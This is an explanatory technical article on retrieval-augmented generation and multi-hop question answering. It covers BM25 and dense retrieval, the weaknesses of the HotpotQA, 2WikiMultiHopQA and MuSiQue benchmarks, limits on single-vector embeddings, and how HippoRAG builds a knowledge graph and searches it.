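# Retrieval-augmented generation and graph-based memory such as HippoRAG: how they work and where they fail on multi-hop questions

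## Background on retrieval and multi-hop questions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model and an outside collection of documents. A search component fetches short passages from the collection, and the language model reads them with the question before writing an answer. Companies use RAG to let a model answer from internal files, and it also supplies facts newer than the model's training data.

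RAG does well when a single passage contains the answer, but it often fails when the answer depends on facts in separate documents. One remedy is to link the documents in a graph in advance, so that a search that finds one document can move on to its neighbours. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024) built such a system, HippoRAG, and one of their example questions, about a Portuguese footballer, illustrates the difficulty.

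### From documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation its name and basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a searchable copy of Wikipedia to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training).

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts every document into short passages, which the system indexes and fetches as units. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word blocks, which gave 21 million passages. A shorter passage is easier to match to a narrow question but may lose the sentence that explains who "he" is, while a longer one takes up more of the text that the model can read at once.

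The retriever, the component that picks passages, then needs a score for how well each passage fits a question. The older approach counts shared words. Its standard form, BM25, comes from the Okapi search system at London's City University, and it adds up a contribution from every question word t that occurs in a passage p:

BM25(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, p) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, p) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |p| / L) ]

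Here f(t, p) is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage p, |p| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few passages contain, so "Alhandra" counts for far more than "in" or "was" in the question "In which district was Alhandra born?" The constants k₁ and b, commonly 1.5 and 0.75, limit how much a passage can gain from repeating a word or from being long.

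BM25 gives no credit for a synonym. Dense retrieval does, because it compares texts by meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. An encoder turns the question into a vector as well. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

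cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies the question and passage vectors number by number, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Lewis and colleagues skipped the division and ranked passages by the dot product q · p alone, which gives the same order when all the vectors have length one.

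They also compared BM25 with trained embeddings as retrievers. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, their system gave exactly the reference answer 31.8% of the time with BM25 and 44.0% with trained embeddings. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, BM25 did slightly better (75.1% against 74.5%). They guess this is because FEVER claims centre on named entities, which may also matter here because names usually connect the parts of a multi-hop question.

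The retriever passes on the k highest-scoring passages. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training. The reader, which is the language model, then produces the answer. In the simpler of their two designs it reads the question with one passage at a time and combines the results, giving more weight to passages with a higher retrieval score:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) · P(answer | question, passage)

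where the sum runs over the top k. In this design the model never has two passages in front of it together, so it cannot join a fact from one to a fact from another. The other design repeats the weighting for every token (a word or part of a word), which lets different parts of an answer draw on different passages. Systems now usually put all k passages into one prompt and leave the joining to the model. They also tend to use a ready-made encoder and language model, where Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and BART together.

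The index serves as a memory that people can edit without retraining the model. To test this, Lewis and colleagues ran the same trained model with two Wikipedia indexes, one from December 2016 and one from 2018. They asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

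The model can still answer from facts stored in its parameters. On Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the retriever found the relevant passages, which complicates many comparisons between retrieval systems.

Retrieval also adds search delay, gives the model more text to read and requires storage for the index (*Mixture-of-Memories*, 2026). Facts held in a model's parameters are quicker to reach, but changing one means retraining or rebuilding the parametric memory.

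### Questions that need more than one passage

A multi-hop question requires facts from two or more passages to answer. In the question "In which district was Alhandra born?", Alhandra is the nickname of the footballer Luís Miguel Assunção Joaquim. The passage about him gives his birthplace as the town of Vila Franca de Xira, and a separate passage about the town places it in the Lisbon District. Each of these two facts is one hop, and together they give the answer, Lisbon.

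The town is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one hop to the next. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) explain the term in *HotpotQA* with a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, where the bridge is Thom Yorke. Questions usually don't name their bridge entity, so a single search for text that resembles the question tends to miss the passage about the town.

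Researchers define a hop in slightly different ways. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the texts a reader must consult, regardless of the number of inferences, whereas *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) counts reasoning steps, each of which relies on the result of an earlier one. For Alhandra, both counts give two. The counts can differ on a question such as which of two people is older, because it needs two texts but neither lookup depends on the other.

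Supporting passages are those a test set marks as necessary to answer a question. The others are distractors, which resemble the question but don't help answer it. For the Alhandra question, the distractors include passages on an Indian neighbourhood in Kannur District, a historic house in Wisconsin and birth certificates, each of which has some connection with districts or birth. The example is imperfect because a reader could guess the right answer from the footballer passage alone, which gives the birthplace as "Vila Franca de Xira, Lisbon".

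A knowledge graph stores such facts as a network, with entities as the nodes and relations as the links between them. Each link is a triple of subject, relation and object. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues obtained (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira) from the footballer passage and (Vila Franca de Xira, is a municipality in, Lisbon District) from the town passage. The town is the same node in both triples, so a path runs from Alhandra to the Lisbon District even though no sentence states that connection. HippoRAG follows such paths with Personalized PageRank, a random walk that keeps restarting at the entities in the question.

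A language model extracted their triples from each passage without a fixed list of permitted relations, a procedure called open information extraction. Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, is a more regular knowledge graph because it has a defined set of properties, such as "father" or "date of birth". One of the standard test sets draws directly on Wikidata.

### The three standard test sets

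Most experiments on multi-hop retrieval use HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA or MuSiQue. All three draw on Wikipedia and provide a small set of paragraphs with each question. The last column below gives the F1 score that Trivedi and colleagues obtained from a model that reads only one paragraph. F1 measures overlap with the reference answer, and this model should score low on a sound multi-hop test.

| Test set | Questions | Hops | Paragraphs per question | One-paragraph model (F1) |
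|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 2 | 10 | 64.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | 2 or 4 | 10 | 60.1 |
| MuSiQue | 24,814 | 2 to 4 | 20 | 32.0 |

To build HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues collected the hyperlinks in the opening paragraph of every English Wikipedia article and sampled pairs of linked articles. They limited the bridge, the article the link points to, to a hand-picked set of pages because broad entities such as countries make poor bridges. Crowd workers saw the two opening paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both and marked the sentences that supported the answer. About a quarter of the tasks instead asked workers to write a question comparing two similar entities, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. The eight distractors are the paragraphs most similar to the question under tf-idf, a simpler relative of BM25.

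HotpotQA is the weakest test of the three, and much of the evidence appeared within a year of its release. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that scores each sentence on its own and so cannot connect two of them. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of the questions, against 5.4% for random choice. One of these questions asks for the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The question is meant to be answered by going from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence containing "Delhi" shares so many words with the question that word matching alone finds it.

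Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, using a model that reads each of the ten paragraphs separately. The model scored 67.1 F1 when the best published system scored 69.8. People can take the shortcut too. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on bridge questions when given all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 without one of the two supporting paragraphs.

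Of 100 bridge questions sorted by hand, only 27 needed multi-hop reasoning. In 35, the distractors were too weak, usually because only one paragraph described the right type of thing. For example, a question about the former name of an animal that a nature reserve protects was easy because only one of the ten paragraphs, on the bonobo, was about an animal. Another 26 contained conditions that a reader could ignore, 8 asked for a single fact and 4 had faulty annotations. Harder distractors, chosen automatically, cut the model's score to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after retraining on similar distractors.

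These shortcuts matter less when the system has to find the paragraphs itself. The same model dropped to about 38 F1 when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of 10 raised its score by less than a point, while adding the two supporting paragraphs by hand raised it to 53.1. For the question about the nature reserve, tf-idf missed the paragraph about bonobos because the question contains no term for them.

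Even as a retrieval test, though, HotpotQA is fairly easy. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used Contriever, an embedding model, to score how similar each question was to its candidate passages. HotpotQA's distractors scored about as low as the least similar supporting passages, so a retriever can distinguish most distractors from the passages it needs. In the other two datasets, the distractors scored closer to the supporting passages.

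Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, built 2WikiMultiHopQA with a program. They took pairs of Wikidata triples that share an entity, checked that the corresponding Wikipedia summaries contain the facts, and filled in question templates. Some questions state both relations, such as who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*. Others use one of 28 logical rules to combine two relations into one. For example, the father of someone's father is a paternal grandfather, so a question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter never mentions the 6th Earl, the bridge entity that links the two facts. Other questions compare two entities directly, or first require a bridge on each side. Asking whether the director of *La La Land* or of *Tenet* was born first is an example of the latter, which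 requires four paragraphs to answer.

Ho and colleagues required that the first paragraph of a chain not contain the final answer, which blocks the most obvious shortcut. A single-hop model still solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions, about 80%, and Ho and colleagues kept these out of the validation and test sets. Trivedi and colleagues later showed that a model could pick out the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0 without seeing the question. Because the questions come from Wikidata, they run from entity to entity along clean relations, and Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that this suits HippoRAG particularly well. A graph method's gains on this dataset are therefore probably larger than they would be on ordinary documents.

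MuSiQue was a response to these faults, and its design starts from the odds of answering each hop correctly. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, working through all k hops succeeds with probability at most pᵏ. For p = 0.8, that is 0.64 with two hops and 0.41 with four. A model that skips to the last hop succeeds with some probability r, which does not shrink as hops are added. A good test therefore keeps r below pᵏ.

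Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two of them when the answer to one was a named entity in the other. They then deleted that entity from the later question and gave the question to trained models with the right paragraph and nine distractors. The researchers discarded the pair if the models could still find the answer, and only 26.5% of the later questions passed this filter. They also discarded pairs whose earlier question the models could answer without any text, since a model might simply remember those facts. Crowd workers rewrote the surviving chains, some of which branched, as single questions. The distractors come from the supporting paragraphs of other questions, so they look like plausible evidence. Without the deletion filter, the score of a model limited to one paragraph rose from 32.0 to 59.2.

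People scored 78.0 F1 on MuSiQue, and the best model of 2021 scored 49.8. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the scores were 83.2 and 79.8. MuSiQue is harder for models, but some of its questions are awkwardly worded. One four-hop question asks when Napoleon occupied Vienna, but identifies the city only as the place where Marie Antoinette's mother died, and Marie Antoinette only as the woman who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The Alhandra question, also from MuSiQue, leaks "Lisbon", which shows that the filter missed some shortcuts.

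Researchers still use these datasets. *KGCaRe* (2026) used 500 HotpotQA questions, *ConRAG* (2026) used MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used all 2,417 answerable validation questions from MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* gives the model the 20 paragraphs that come with each question, so it tests reading but not retrieval. To test retrieval, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues sampled 1,000 validation questions from each dataset and pooled all their paragraphs, which gave 9,221 passages for HotpotQA, 6,119 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11,656 for MuSiQue. Searching these pools is harder than choosing from the 10 or 20 paragraphs that come with each question, but the pools are far smaller than the 21 million passages the original RAG system searched.

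### Measuring retrieval and answers

Two common metrics measure how well the retriever works. Recall@k is the share of a question's supporting passages that appear in the top k results, averaged over all questions. All-recall@k is the share of questions for which all the supporting passages appear in the top k.

The Alhandra question has two supporting passages. ColBERTv2, a strong dense retriever, returned the footballer passage first and then two irrelevant ones, so its recall@3 is 1/2 and its all-recall@3 is 0. HippoRAG returned the passages on the footballer, the town and Portugal, so both its scores are 1. All-recall is more informative for multi-hop questions because a retriever that repeated ColBERTv2's result on every such question would have a recall@3 of 50%, even though the reader would always lack a needed fact. Its all-recall@3 would be zero.

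A small k also limits both scores. A four-hop question with four supporting passages cannot score above 1/2 on recall@2, and its all-recall@2 is always 0. MuSiQue's validation set has 1,252 two-hop questions, 760 three-hop questions and 405 four-hop questions. Even a perfect retriever would therefore score about 81% on recall@2 and about 52% on all-recall@2.

Exact match and F1 concern the reader's final answer. Exact match is 1 if the answer equals the reference answer, normally after removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

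F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reader answers "Lisbon District" and the reference answer is "Lisbon". Exact match is 0. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. If the reader writes "He was born in the Lisbon District", the answer is just as correct, but precision falls to 1/6 and F1 to 0.29. Two systems' answer scores can therefore differ partly because one reader writes shorter answers, so a comparison is fair only when both systems use the same reader and the same prompt.

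## A single search by embedding similarity

The simplest RAG system runs one dense search and gives the results to the reader model. On a multi-hop question, this search usually finds the passage about the person or thing the question names but often misses the passage needed for the next hop.

### Why the second passage looks irrelevant

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MuSiQue: "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The search used NV-Embed-v2, NVIDIA's seven-billion-parameter embedding model. Its top three passages were about Erik Hort, Horton Park in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and the English county of Hertfordshire. The Hort passage gives his birthplace as Montebello, New York, but the question doesn't mention Montebello, and the passage on it was not in the top three. The two wrong passages probably scored well because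 "Horton" resembles "Hort" and Hertfordshire is a county.

The system computes the embedding of each passage in advance, from the words of that passage alone. In the score q · p, the vector q depends only on the question and the vector p only on the passage. The Montebello passage is relevant because of a fact about Erik Hort in a different passage, but its score would be the same if the collection contained nothing about him. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues made this point in 2024 when they wrote that RAG systems encode each passage in isolation.

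The same problem affects questions that identify the answer by two facts found in different passages. One example in the HippoRAG paper is the question of which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. If separate passages cover Thomas Südhof's position at Stanford and his research on Alzheimer's, each matches only half of the question, as do the passages on every other Stanford professor and Alzheimer's researcher. ColBERTv2's top three results were about other people.

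### How the misses compound

*The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) quotes a MuSiQue question that needs three passages. It asks for the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of *Scanderbeg*. The composer is Vivaldi, the city is Venice and the bridge is the Rialto. A retriever that finds each passage independently with probability 0.7 has an average recall of 70%, but it finds all three passages only 34% of the time (0.7³). With two passages the figure is 49%, and with four it is 24%.

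In 2024 Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured both recall and all-recall for ColBERTv2 on their 1,000 questions from each test set (all figures in per cent):

| Test set | Recall@2 | All-recall@2 | Recall@5 | All-recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 37.9 | 6.8 | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.2 | 25.1 | 68.2 | 37.1 |
| HotpotQA | 64.7 | 33.3 | 79.3 | 59.0 |

On MuSiQue, ColBERTv2's top five results included about half of the supporting passages, but the complete set for fewer than one question in six. The same multiplication gives a close estimate of about 17%, using a probability of 0.492 per passage and MuSiQue's mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions.

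The misses are not independent, however, as the HotpotQA figures show. Every HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, so recall equals the share of questions with both found plus half the share with exactly one found. ColBERTv2's recall@5 was 79.3% and its all-recall@5 was 59.0%, so it found exactly one passage for 40.6% of the questions and neither for only 0.4%. Independent misses would have left about 4% with neither. One of the two passages is almost always easy to find, and nearly all the failures come from missing the other.

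### Better embedding models

Newer embedding models find many more of the supporting passages. In the 2025 comparison by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, recall@5 on MuSiQue was 46.6% for Contriever and 49.1% for GTR, two older and smaller models. Three models with about seven billion parameters scored higher: GTE-Qwen2 reached 63.6%, GritLM 65.9% and NV-Embed-v2 69.7%. On HotpotQA, NV-Embed-v2 reached 94.5%, compared with 75.3% for Contriever, which leaves little room for improvement on that test.

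Progress on MuSiQue seems to have stalled since NVIDIA released NV-Embed-v2 in 2024. Sanchez and Dehnad tested thirteen embedding models on the same 1,000 questions and 11,656 passages. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, released in July 2026, had the highest recall@5 at 69.79%, followed by NV-Embed-v2 at 69.55%. Google's Gemini embedding-001 scored 67.24% and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 59.48%. The top two models scored the same on 779 questions and split the rest 112 to 109. With 1,000 questions, the test could not have detected a difference smaller than about 1.7 points. Sanchez and Dehnad also found that changing the wording and layout of the query changed one model's score by 11.6 points, so small gaps between models in different papers mean little.

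A larger embedding model does not help much by itself either. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) compared embedding models on all three multi-hop test sets and found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B did not clearly beat the version with half as many parameters. The paper proposes a competing retrieval method, which could bias the comparison, but Sanchez and Dehnad's figures support the same conclusion.

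At a recall of 70%, most questions are still missing at least one supporting passage. *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that NV-Embed-v2 put at least one supporting passage in the top five for 98.5% of the MuSiQue questions, but all the supporting passages for only 37.6%. The second figure is more than twice ColBERTv2's, and the pattern is the same as on HotpotQA. Recall@5 was 77.9% on two-hop questions, 68.9% on three-hop and 46.2% on four-hop. A separate run in *Read the Route* (2026), on 800 of the questions, gave 78.2%, 69.6% and 43.5%.

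*Calibrated Fusion* attributes missed passages to competition for the top five places. This is part of the explanation, since a four-hop question has four supporting passages, which leaves room for only one irrelevant passage. But when Sanchez and Dehnad doubled the number of places to ten, NV-Embed-v2's recall rose only to 78.1%, so more than a fifth of the supporting passages still ranked below tenth.

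Some of the progress may also come from facts that the newer models learned in training. An encoder that has learned where Erik Hort comes from could place the question near the Montebello passage without using any other passage in the collection, and MuSiQue's passages all come from Wikipedia, which is usually in language models' training data. If so, the gains would be smaller on a company's internal files.

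### The limit on what one vector can return

Even a perfectly trained embedding model faces a mathematical limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions (numbers in each vector) a system needs to be able to return every possible set of k documents from a collection of n. A set can be returned only if some question vector scores every document in it above every document outside it. They required a gap of at least 2γ between the two groups' scores, so that small errors would not change the result, and gave all vectors length one.

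Their proof counts how many question vectors fit in the available space. Take two different sets, S and T, with question vectors u and w. Pick a document a that is only in S and a document b that is only in T. The vector u must score a at least 2γ above b, and w must score b at least 2γ above a. Adding the two conditions gives

(u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ

The difference between two vectors of length one has length at most 2, so u and w must lie at least 2γ apart. This holds for every pair of sets. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each question vector without any two balls overlapping, and all the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the number of sets, C(n, k), is at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives

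d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues regard as roughly typical, and 10,000 documents, the lower bound is 8 dimensions for sets of two, 233 for sets of 100 and 1,354 for sets of 1,000. To see what is achievable in practice, they optimized the vectors directly on the test by gradient descent, without a language model. For all pairs among 100 documents, this needed more than 18 dimensions, where the bound is 4. Extrapolating far beyond their runs, which used at most 45 dimensions, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would suffice for all pairs among about 4 million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million.

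They then built a test called LIMIT from very simple text. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes one particular thing. Two documents answer each question, and the questions cover nearly every pair among 46 documents. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46. The table gives each model's recall, in per cent, at its full size.

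| Retriever | All 50,000: recall@2 | All 50,000: recall@100 | 46 documents: recall@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

BM25 does well because the questions and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 documents at once.

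LIMIT is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because vectors optimized directly, rather than produced by a model from text, can represent its 46-document version in 12 dimensions. The models that failed on that version have between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the failure suggests other weaknesses, and their training experiment supports this. A model trained on similar questions reached a recall@10 of at most 2.8%, while one trained on the test questions themselves exceeded 98%. The vectors had enough dimensions to represent the answers, but training on similar questions did not teach the model to answer new ones.

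Several replies make the same point mathematically. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that without a required gap, the number of dimensions needed is proportional to k and does not depend on the size of the collection. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper used a bound without a gap, and they now concede that this bound depends only on k. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a collection of n documents, a dimension on the order of k · log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for the largest possible gap. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a much larger collection needs only slightly longer vectors.

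In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed in 20 existing data sets and used the known answers to compute the best question vector they could find for each question. On nearly all the data sets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. Real encoders, given only the text of the question, rarely retrieved more than 50%. Fine-tuning did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that share few words with their relevant documents, a fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a recall of 98% on the training questions and 25% on new ones.

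Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task in which a small network could encode questions perfectly, but any learner that sees only averages over the training data would need exponentially many such averages to beat chance. They admit that the task is contrived, and a learner that looks at individual examples can solve it quickly. Their experiments are stronger evidence than this task, though a better training method might still narrow the gap.

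In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of retrieval tasks for which single vectors need exponential size, but a moderate number of vectors per text is enough. Given Wang and colleagues' result, these tasks presumably involve questions with very many relevant documents.

Multi-hop questions, by contrast, need only two to four passages. For k = 4 passages from the n = 11,656 in the MuSiQue pool, k · ln(n/k) is about 32. Common embedding models have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, which is plenty even if the constant factor multiplying 32 is fairly large. Multi-hop questions also require few of the possible combinations of passages. Weller and colleagues found that at least one question needs both documents in 8.5% of the possible pairs in LIMIT, but in only 0.0037% in HotpotQA.

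ColBERTv2 offers a more direct check, because the single-vector limit does not apply to it. It keeps a separate vector for every token and scores a passage as

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

For each token in the question, ColBERTv2 finds the best-matching token in the passage, then adds up the scores of these matches. On LIMIT, *No More K-means* (2026) reports a recall@5 above 70% for ColBERTv2 and below 5% for single-vector models. But on MuSiQue, ColBERTv2 reaches 49.2%, while the single-vector NV-Embed-v2 reaches 69.7%. Matching individual tokens does not help when the question does not mention Montebello.

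The theorem therefore explains little of the failure on multi-hop questions. A question vector close to both the Hort passage and the Montebello passage very probably exists, but an encoder that takes only the question as input cannot produce it unless it learned Hort's birthplace in training. Otherwise, the system has to get that fact from the collection, either by linking the two passages in advance, as HippoRAG does, or by reading the first passage and then searching again.

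## HippoRAG and its graph search

HippoRAG links passages in a graph in advance, then searches the graph with a random walk that starts from the entities in the question. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues based its name and layout on a theory of human memory.

### The theory behind the name

Teyler and Discenna (1986), in *The Hippocampal Memory Indexing Theory*, proposed that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores memories, and that the hippocampus, a small curved structure deep beneath it, stores an index that links their parts. An experience activates many separate areas of the neocortex, and the hippocampus records which ones were active together. When something such as a familiar smell later reactivates a few of those areas, the index reactivates the others and the whole memory returns. In this account, the hippocampus stores only the locations of the cortical areas that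 hold the content, according to the review *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Fear Memory*. Teyler and Rudy (2007) updated the theory in *The hippocampal indexing theory and episodic memory*.

Neuroscientists use the term "pattern completion" for the recovery of a whole memory from a fragment. Pattern separation keeps the records of similar experiences distinct. The theory also explains how people can learn something new without disturbing what they already know, because a new memory changes the index but not the neocortex's representations. This property appealed to Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, who wanted a memory that a language model could add to without retraining.

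Some experiments support the theory. Engram neurons are the cells that were active when an animal formed a particular memory. According to the review *Engram neurons*, when researchers inhibit these cells in the hippocampus, the matching cells in the cortex reactivate less and the animal retrieves the memory less well. Researchers have also recorded index-like "barcode" activity in the hippocampus of chickadees, birds that hide food and return for it, according to *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus*.

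The theory is not settled, though. Tanaka and McHugh (2018), in *The Hippocampal Engram as a Memory Index*, contrast it with the cognitive map theory, which holds that the hippocampus mainly represents the space in which events happen. They argue that their findings reconcile the two. Researchers also disagree about old memories. Under the standard consolidation theory, old memories come to depend on the neocortex and no longer need the hippocampus. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* compares this theory with others.

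HippoRAG has a counterpart for each of three brain regions:

| Brain region | Role in the theory | Counterpart in HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Processes perceptions and stores memories | A language model that extracts triples from passages and entities from questions |
| Parahippocampal regions | Carry signals between the neocortex and the hippocampus | An embedding model that links similar phrases and matches a question's entities to the graph |
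| Hippocampus | Holds the index and completes memories from partial cues | The knowledge graph, searched with Personalized PageRank |

HippoRAG resembles the brain's memory system only loosely. The neocortex stores memories, but HippoRAG keeps its passages in an ordinary text collection, not in the language model that stands in for the neocortex. The hippocampal index has no content, whereas the nodes of HippoRAG's graph are phrases copied from the text. The hippocampus links areas that were active at the same moment, while HippoRAG links two phrases when the language model finds a relation between them in a passage.

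The theory inspired HippoRAG's design but is not evidence that the design works. A random walk could be a poor way to find passages even if the theory is right about brains, and good retrieval scores would not support the theory. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Griffiths, Steyvers and Firl, which found that the words people recall correlate with scores from PageRank, the algorithm on which HippoRAG's search is based. That finding concerns people's memory for words, so HippoRAG has to be judged by its retrieval tests.

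### Building the graph

The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the main experiments, first lists the named entities in each passage, then rereads the passage with that list and writes the triples. Each prompt contains one solved example, a three-sentence paragraph about an Indian radio station called Radio City. The sample answer contains seven entities, including Radio City, India and 3 July 2001, followed by 12 triples such as (Radio City, located in, India) and (PlanetRadiocity.com, is, music portal).

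The instructions require at least one named entity in each triple, and preferably two. They also require the model to replace pronouns with names, so a sentence beginning "It plays Hindi" yields (Radio City, plays songs in, Hindi). This works only if the name appears in the same passage, because the model processes one passage at a time.

Triples lose information. In the sample paragraph, Radio City is India's first private FM station, but none of the 12 triples includes the word "first". This loss affects only the search, because the reader model still receives the original passage.

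Every distinct phrase in the triples becomes a node of the graph. Passages often use different names for the same thing, so the embedding model also compares the phrases with each other and adds a synonymy edge wherever the cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. The aim is to connect pairs such as "US" and "United States". That example comes from Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi (2026), in *SHREK*, who build a similar graph with a stricter threshold of 0.88. Here are the sizes of HippoRAG's graphs for the three test sets, with ColBERTv2 as the embedding model:

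| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 91,729 | 42,694 | 82,157 |
| Triples | 107,448 | 50,671 | 98,709 |
| Synonymy edges | 191,636 | 82,526 | 171,856 |

The language model extracted about nine triples per passage on MuSiQue. The synonymy edges outnumber the triples in all three graphs, and MuSiQue has more than two per node. Few phrases have that many real synonyms, so many of these edges probably join phrases that merely look alike. They still help on balance, since removing them lowered recall@5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 89.1% to 85.6%.

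The last part of the index is a matrix with a row for each phrase and a column for each passage. Each cell counts how often the phrase occurs in the passage. For MuSiQue, the matrix has about 1.07 billion cells, nearly all zero. The matrix connects the graph to the text, because the graph walk scores phrases while the reader model takes passages as input.

Indexing 10,000 passages this way took about an hour and cost $15 at 2024 prices, compared with seven minutes for ColBERTv2 alone. Adding a passage later requires only extracting its triples and attaching them to the graph, whereas systems that summarize groups of documents in advance have to redo some of their summaries.

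### From the question to the seed nodes

The language model also extracts the named entities from the question. For "In which district was Alhandra born?" it finds one, Alhandra. The embedding model then compares each entity with all the nodes and picks the node with the highest cosine similarity. The random walk restarts at these seed nodes.

The system picks the closest node even when no node is close. If the graph had no node for Stanford, for example, the walk might start from Stanford Medical Center. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore tested a variant that sets a minimum similarity for these matches. If any entity in the question falls below it, the variant rescales the passage scores from HippoRAG and from an ordinary dense retriever to run from 0 to 1, then averages the two.

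The seeds do not all count equally. Each one receives a weight called node specificity,

sᵢ = 1 / |Pᵢ|

where Pᵢ is the set of passages from which the language model extracted phrase i. Suppose a question names Stanford and Alzheimer's, and that the model extracted "Stanford" from two passages and "Alzheimer's" from four. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so two thirds of the restarts go to Stanford. The rarer phrase gets more weight because it narrows the search further.

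Inverse document frequency, the word weight in BM25, serves the same purpose but depends on the total number of passages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that a brain would need to gather that total from the whole index at every retrieval, whereas each node could keep its own passage count. The brain analogy influenced this engineering choice, and they concede that a computer has no such difficulty.

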